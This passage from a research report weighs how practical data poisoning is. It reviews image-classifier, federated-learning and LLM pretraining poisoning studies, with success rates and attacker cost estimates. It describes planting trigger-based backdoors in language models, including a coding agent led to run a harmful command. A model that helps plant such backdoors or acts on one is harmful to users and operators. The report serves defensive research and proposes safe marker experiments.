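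Attackers who poison text data may have advantages that the experiments leave out. Graf and colleagues point out that developers of open models publish their data sources and filtering tools, which an attacker can study. They also expect that when a language has little online text, an attacker can saturate it more easily. Most of the experiments used English, so they provide little evidence about this risk.

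Scoring can make an attack look more or less dangerous than it is. Graf and colleagues measured a preference by comparing the probabilities of two sentences that differed only in which company they favoured. A shift in those probabilities need not change what the model writes. Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries is reasonable for an attacker who can reach thousands of agents, but it overstates the danger to any one user. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to concepts borrowed from work on classifiers, which do not fully suit models that generate text.

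Real defenders also have one advantage over attackers. Souly and colleagues note that the attacker has to commit to the poison first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the trained model. This helps only if the defender has some idea of what to look for.

### Image attacks under ordinary training settings

*Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) tested four published attacks on image classifiers, changing one test condition at a time and running 100 trials for each result.

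One of the attacks, feature collision, aims to make a classifier mislabel a single chosen picture, the target. The attacker slightly alters some training pictures from another class, leaving their labels correct, until a network represents them almost as it represents the target. If f(x) is the network's internal vector for picture x, x_t is the target and x_b is the unaltered training picture, the attacker looks for

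argmin over x of ‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β ‖x − x_b‖²

The β term limits how visibly the pictures change. A classifier trained on the altered pictures tends to give the target the same label as those pictures. But the attacker calculates f with their own network, so the attack works well only if the victim's network represents pictures in a similar way.

In its original setting, feature collision succeeded in 92% of trials. Its success rate fell to 51% when the victim also trained on flipped and cropped copies of the images, as most developers do. The same change reduced the success rate of a related attack, convex polytope, from 88% to 19%. Three of the four attacks tested succeeded less than 20% of the time when the victim's network differed from the attacker's. Flipping the target picture horizontally cut feature collision's success rate to 7%, so the attack would be a poor way to hide a physical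 object, which a camera sees from many angles.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks, including two newer ones, under the same rules. The table gives some of the success rates on CIFAR-10. In the first two columns of results, the victim trained only the last layer of an existing network.

| Attack | Attacker has the victim's network | Attacker has a different network | Victim trains from scratch |
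|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Bullseye Polytope (newer) | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Witches' Brew (newer) | Not tested | Not tested | 26% |

On a dataset with more varied images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials against networks trained from scratch. The older attacks were therefore much weaker than their original papers suggested, but attacks were already improving. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that many of the methods pose no practical threat but that some recent ones should worry practitioners.

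These results do not apply directly to poisoning language models. The poison that Souly's and Hu's groups used does not depend on a copy of the victim's network, so a mismatch between networks would not weaken it in the same way. One of the benchmark's results did foreshadow a later finding. When the researchers kept the poison rate at 1% and changed the size of the dataset, success rates followed no consistent trend, and they warned against using the rate alone to compare attacks.

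### Federated learning across many phones

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to some users' devices. Each device trains the model on local data and returns an update, and the server averages the updates. An attacker who controls some devices can poison the data on them. An attacker who has broken into the devices' software can also write harmful updates directly. This is called model poisoning, and it falls outside this report's definition of data poisoning.

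*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that earlier research gave attackers in federated learning implausible resources. Studies of attacks that lower overall accuracy had assumed that the attacker controlled 20% to 50% of the participants. Google's phone keyboard, which uses federated learning, has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 for a cheap phone, buying them would cost more than $6 billion. The paper puts the realistic upper limit at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which takes more work because the attacker has to break into the devices.

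They then designed stronger attacks than the existing ones and tested them within these limits. With plain averaging and no defence, accuracy changed as follows:

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of devices | Model poisoning, 0.01% of devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper gives conflicting figures for the loss caused by data poisoning on a third dataset, of handwritten characters: two percentage points in one place and about five in another.

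Simple defences reduced the losses further. One of them, norm-bounding, shrinks any update whose length exceeds a fixed limit, so no single device can shift the average very far. With this or either of two more elaborate defences, the losses were at most about one percentage point at realistic shares. Limiting how much data each device could contribute also worked well against data poisoning.

The result for plain averaging is less reassuring than Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest. A loss of nine percentage points on the shopping records would matter to most companies. They explain the general robustness by the server's random choice of devices, which leaves many rounds without an attacker. If a share M of the devices is compromised and the server picks n per round, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is

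1 − (1 − M)ⁿ

The experiments used 25 to 50 devices per round. If 0.01% of all devices are compromised, a round of 50 has a 0.5% chance of including at least one of them. According to the paper, real systems may use up to 5,000 devices per round, which raises the chance to 39%, and a single harmful update can stop a model from learning if the server has no defence. The accuracy figures also come from the best model in the whole training run, so they leave out any damage after that point. An operator who tests every version could go back to the best one, but only with reliable test data.

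The study covers only attacks that lower accuracy for everyone, so it provides no evidence about backdoors. Nor does the realistic limit of 0.1% show that pretraining is safe, because the poison that succeeded in Souly and colleagues' largest model was a far smaller share of the data. Researchers studying backdoors and pretraining can still ask, as this study does, what an attacker would have to buy, build and maintain.

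### Whether attackers would choose something simpler

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) extend this question to attacks on machine learning in general. They argue that attackers pick the cheapest way to reach their goal, and that researchers rarely compare costs. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks or defences for machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. About 89% tested only neural networks, and 80% used standard benchmark datasets. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of them counted people's working time, according to Apruzzese and colleagues' conference slides.

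Some of the evidence about real attackers comes from a security company whose classifier looks for phishing pages, which imitate legitimate sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the classifier was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. In a small sample of the rest, researchers found tricks that phishers had used for decades. They also studied a 2021 contest to fool a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Counting queries alone would miss the extra time the winners took. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than on optimisation.

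All of this evidence concerns attackers who try to fool a finished model, so it applies only indirectly to poisoning. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)". Such attacks could occur without appearing in incident records, just as poisoning could occur without being confirmed.

The argument is strongest against poison that needs heavy optimisation. It is weaker against writing a few hundred documents by a fixed recipe and posting them, which requires no gradients. But the attacker may have an even simpler option. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews reported attacks, mainly from MITRE ATLAS, and examines whether the attacker in each case would have had an easier way to reach the same goal. If so, the attacker would have no reason to carry out the reported attack.

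An attacker who could get the same result through live search has little reason to poison a pretraining corpus. Poisoning makes more sense for an attacker who wants a coding agent to run a harmful command months later on machines they cannot otherwise reach. Prompt injection could also do this, but only if the agent reads the planted text.

### Why the results cannot simply be multiplied

Combining a poison count with an inclusion probability seems to give the cost of a complete attack, as in Graf and colleagues' estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages. For any particular poison a, the correct calculation is

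attempts = k(a) ÷ p(a)

where k(a) is the number of documents needed to affect the finished model and p(a) is the chance that one such document gets through. Both have to describe the same poison. Here k comes from long documents that teach a model to produce gibberish, while p comes from short, fluent questions and answers.

Filtering and rewriting can also make deployment differ from the laboratory. A short comment seldom changes whether a quality filter accepts a page, but a passage containing gibberish and as long as the laboratory documents would make up much of many pages and could get them rejected. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, which keep almost no gibberish, the estimate for the gibberish attack would rise from roughly 186,000 pages to about 15 million.

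The next table shows what the experiments have measured for four kinds of poison. No row has a complete set of measurements for a realistic attack.

| Planted behaviour | Amount with a clear effect before post-training | Survival of rewriting | Effect after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 long documents | 1.2% | Persisted, but with more poison |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | Not established | Trigger 6.7%, content 70.0% | No consistent loss of safety |
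| Preference for a company | About 520,000 tokens in a 1.3-billion-parameter model | 65.3% | Small |
| Command after a company name | About 500,000 short documents | Not tested | Strong in small agents |

Graf and colleagues measured both the inclusion and the effect of the preference for a company, so it allows the closest thing to a like-for-like calculation. At their lowest poison rate, the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens, or 10,400 surviving comments at 50 tokens each. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages, about 260,000 of them with comment sections. After clean fine-tuning, the preference would shift by 2.3 percentage points.

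Even this calculation combines texts in slightly different formats. The comments in the inclusion test were labelled as questions and answers, while the poison behind the 2.3-point shift imitated a chat between a user and an assistant. After rewriting, the claim survived in 65.3% of pages, but the question-and-answer form survived in only 34.3%. This loss may matter because, in the 1.3-billion-parameter model at a 0.1% poison rate, labelled poison left a shift of 2.2 points after fine-tuning and unlabelled poison left none. The researchers tested each pair of companies on only 20 new questions, so differences this small may be noise. If they are real, about half of the claims that survive rewriting would be in a form that has no lasting effect on larger models.

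Averages also don't show that comments tend to succeed or fail together. If there is an even chance that a developer strips comments from every page, the average inclusion probability halves. Posting twice as many comments wouldn't help, because the original number would be enough unless the developer strips comments, in which case all of them would be lost. Near-identical comments carry a similar risk, since one filter for repeated passages could remove them all.

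### The dispute over whether poisoning is practical

Those who call poisoning practical argue that an attacker needs little access. Carlini and colleagues' attacker needs only a few expired domains, and Graf and colleagues assume an attacker who has no access to the developer's systems and no control over which pages a crawler visits. On this view, developers should not wait for a confirmed case, because a hidden backdoor might never be found. Security engineers routinely plan for attackers more capable than any they have seen. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out such attackers in future.

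Sceptics reply that no experiment has followed one piece of poison through every stage of an attack. Each study assumes that the attacker has already achieved at least one thing, such as placing poison in the corpus, learning about the network or controlling a quarter of the participants. Combining these generous assumptions can make an unlikely attack look routine. Defences also require money and computing power and sometimes reduce accuracy, and a company that spends money on preventing an improbable attack has less to spend on protection against stolen passwords or prompt injection, which attackers already use.

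The two sides often have different attacks in mind. The sceptics' experimental evidence is strongest for optimised image poison and for attacks that need a large share of federated devices. The recent work on language models involves neither, though the sceptics' point about cheaper alternatives still applies to it. The case that poisoning is practical is stronger for an attacker who supplies a fine-tuning dataset than for one who publishes a web page. For the second attacker, researchers have shown that each step is possible separately, but not that the same poison can get through all of them.

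### Experiments that would join the stages

The simplest fix is to run poisoned documents through the full public pipeline and train on whatever survives, so that the number of surviving documents is measured instead of assumed. Researchers could place several harmless backdoors in saved copies of web pages, such as an invented word followed by a fixed, innocuous sentence. They would write each one in different styles and lengths, process the pages with and without rewriting, and train models on the output. After ordinary post-training, they would test which backdoors remained.

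This requires no access to a company and no posting on live sites. Computing power is not a serious obstacle at small scale either. Graf and colleagues' largest model took about nine hours on four nodes of Nvidia H100 processors. With eight processors per node at $2 an hour each, that would cost less than $600, so a laboratory could afford several runs with and without the backdoors. Results from models this small would still not show what happens at commercial scale.

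Researchers cannot tell from saved pages what crawlers collect or moderators delete. To find out, they could publish harmless marker texts, such as short statements about invented places, on their own sites and in comment sections whose owners had agreed. In Graf and colleagues' tests, about 4% of comments on captured pages passed text extraction and the filters. If a crawler reached only 37% of the pages, as in the *Data Scout* comparison with Common Crawl, about ten of 700 markers would reach the finished corpus. If none did, the true inclusion rate for such pages would probably be below 0.4%. Sites whose owners volunteer may be better moderated than average, so the result would not describe the whole web.

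Anyone could search a public corpus for the markers. For a closed corpus, the developer would have to run the search, but it could do so for an outside team and report only how many markers remained after each step, without publishing its filters or data.

To find out whether the model had learned a marker, researchers could first write 100 similar statements for each marker, publish one chosen at random and keep the other 99 private. They would then check which of the 100 the model assigned the highest probability, with live search switched off. If the model had learned nothing, the published statement would rank first 1% of the time, so this would happen by luck for three of ten markers only about once in 9,000 tests. The researchers would need the model's token probabilities, which a commercial service may not provide. They should also publish different markers on different numbers of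 pages, because a single appearance may be too little for the model to learn from.

A developer could add a direct comparison by inserting further markers into the corpus at known counts, along with the harmless backdoors that Zhang and colleagues proposed. The developer could use the inserted texts to measure how much exposure the model needs and the published ones to measure how much it gets from the web. Testing before and after post-training would connect the two measurements within one model.

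The same runs could test defenders fairly. A separate team would receive the corpus and the model without knowing what the markers looked like or whether the corpus contained any. Some corpora should be clean, so that the test also measures false alarms. The organisers could then delete the documents the team identified and retrain a small model to see whether the planted behaviour disappeared. For a commercial model, this test would require much deeper access than a marker count, since the team would have to read the training data.

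Researchers could reduce the ethical risk of posting marked texts on live sites by getting the site owners' consent and using harmless wording, and they could publish the list of markers afterwards so that developers could remove them. But because the markers would be harmless and the texts posted with permission, the experiment could not test how safety training would affect a harmful behaviour or how moderators would respond to a spam campaign. Researchers would have to study those parts of an attack on private copies of websites and on models they do not release.
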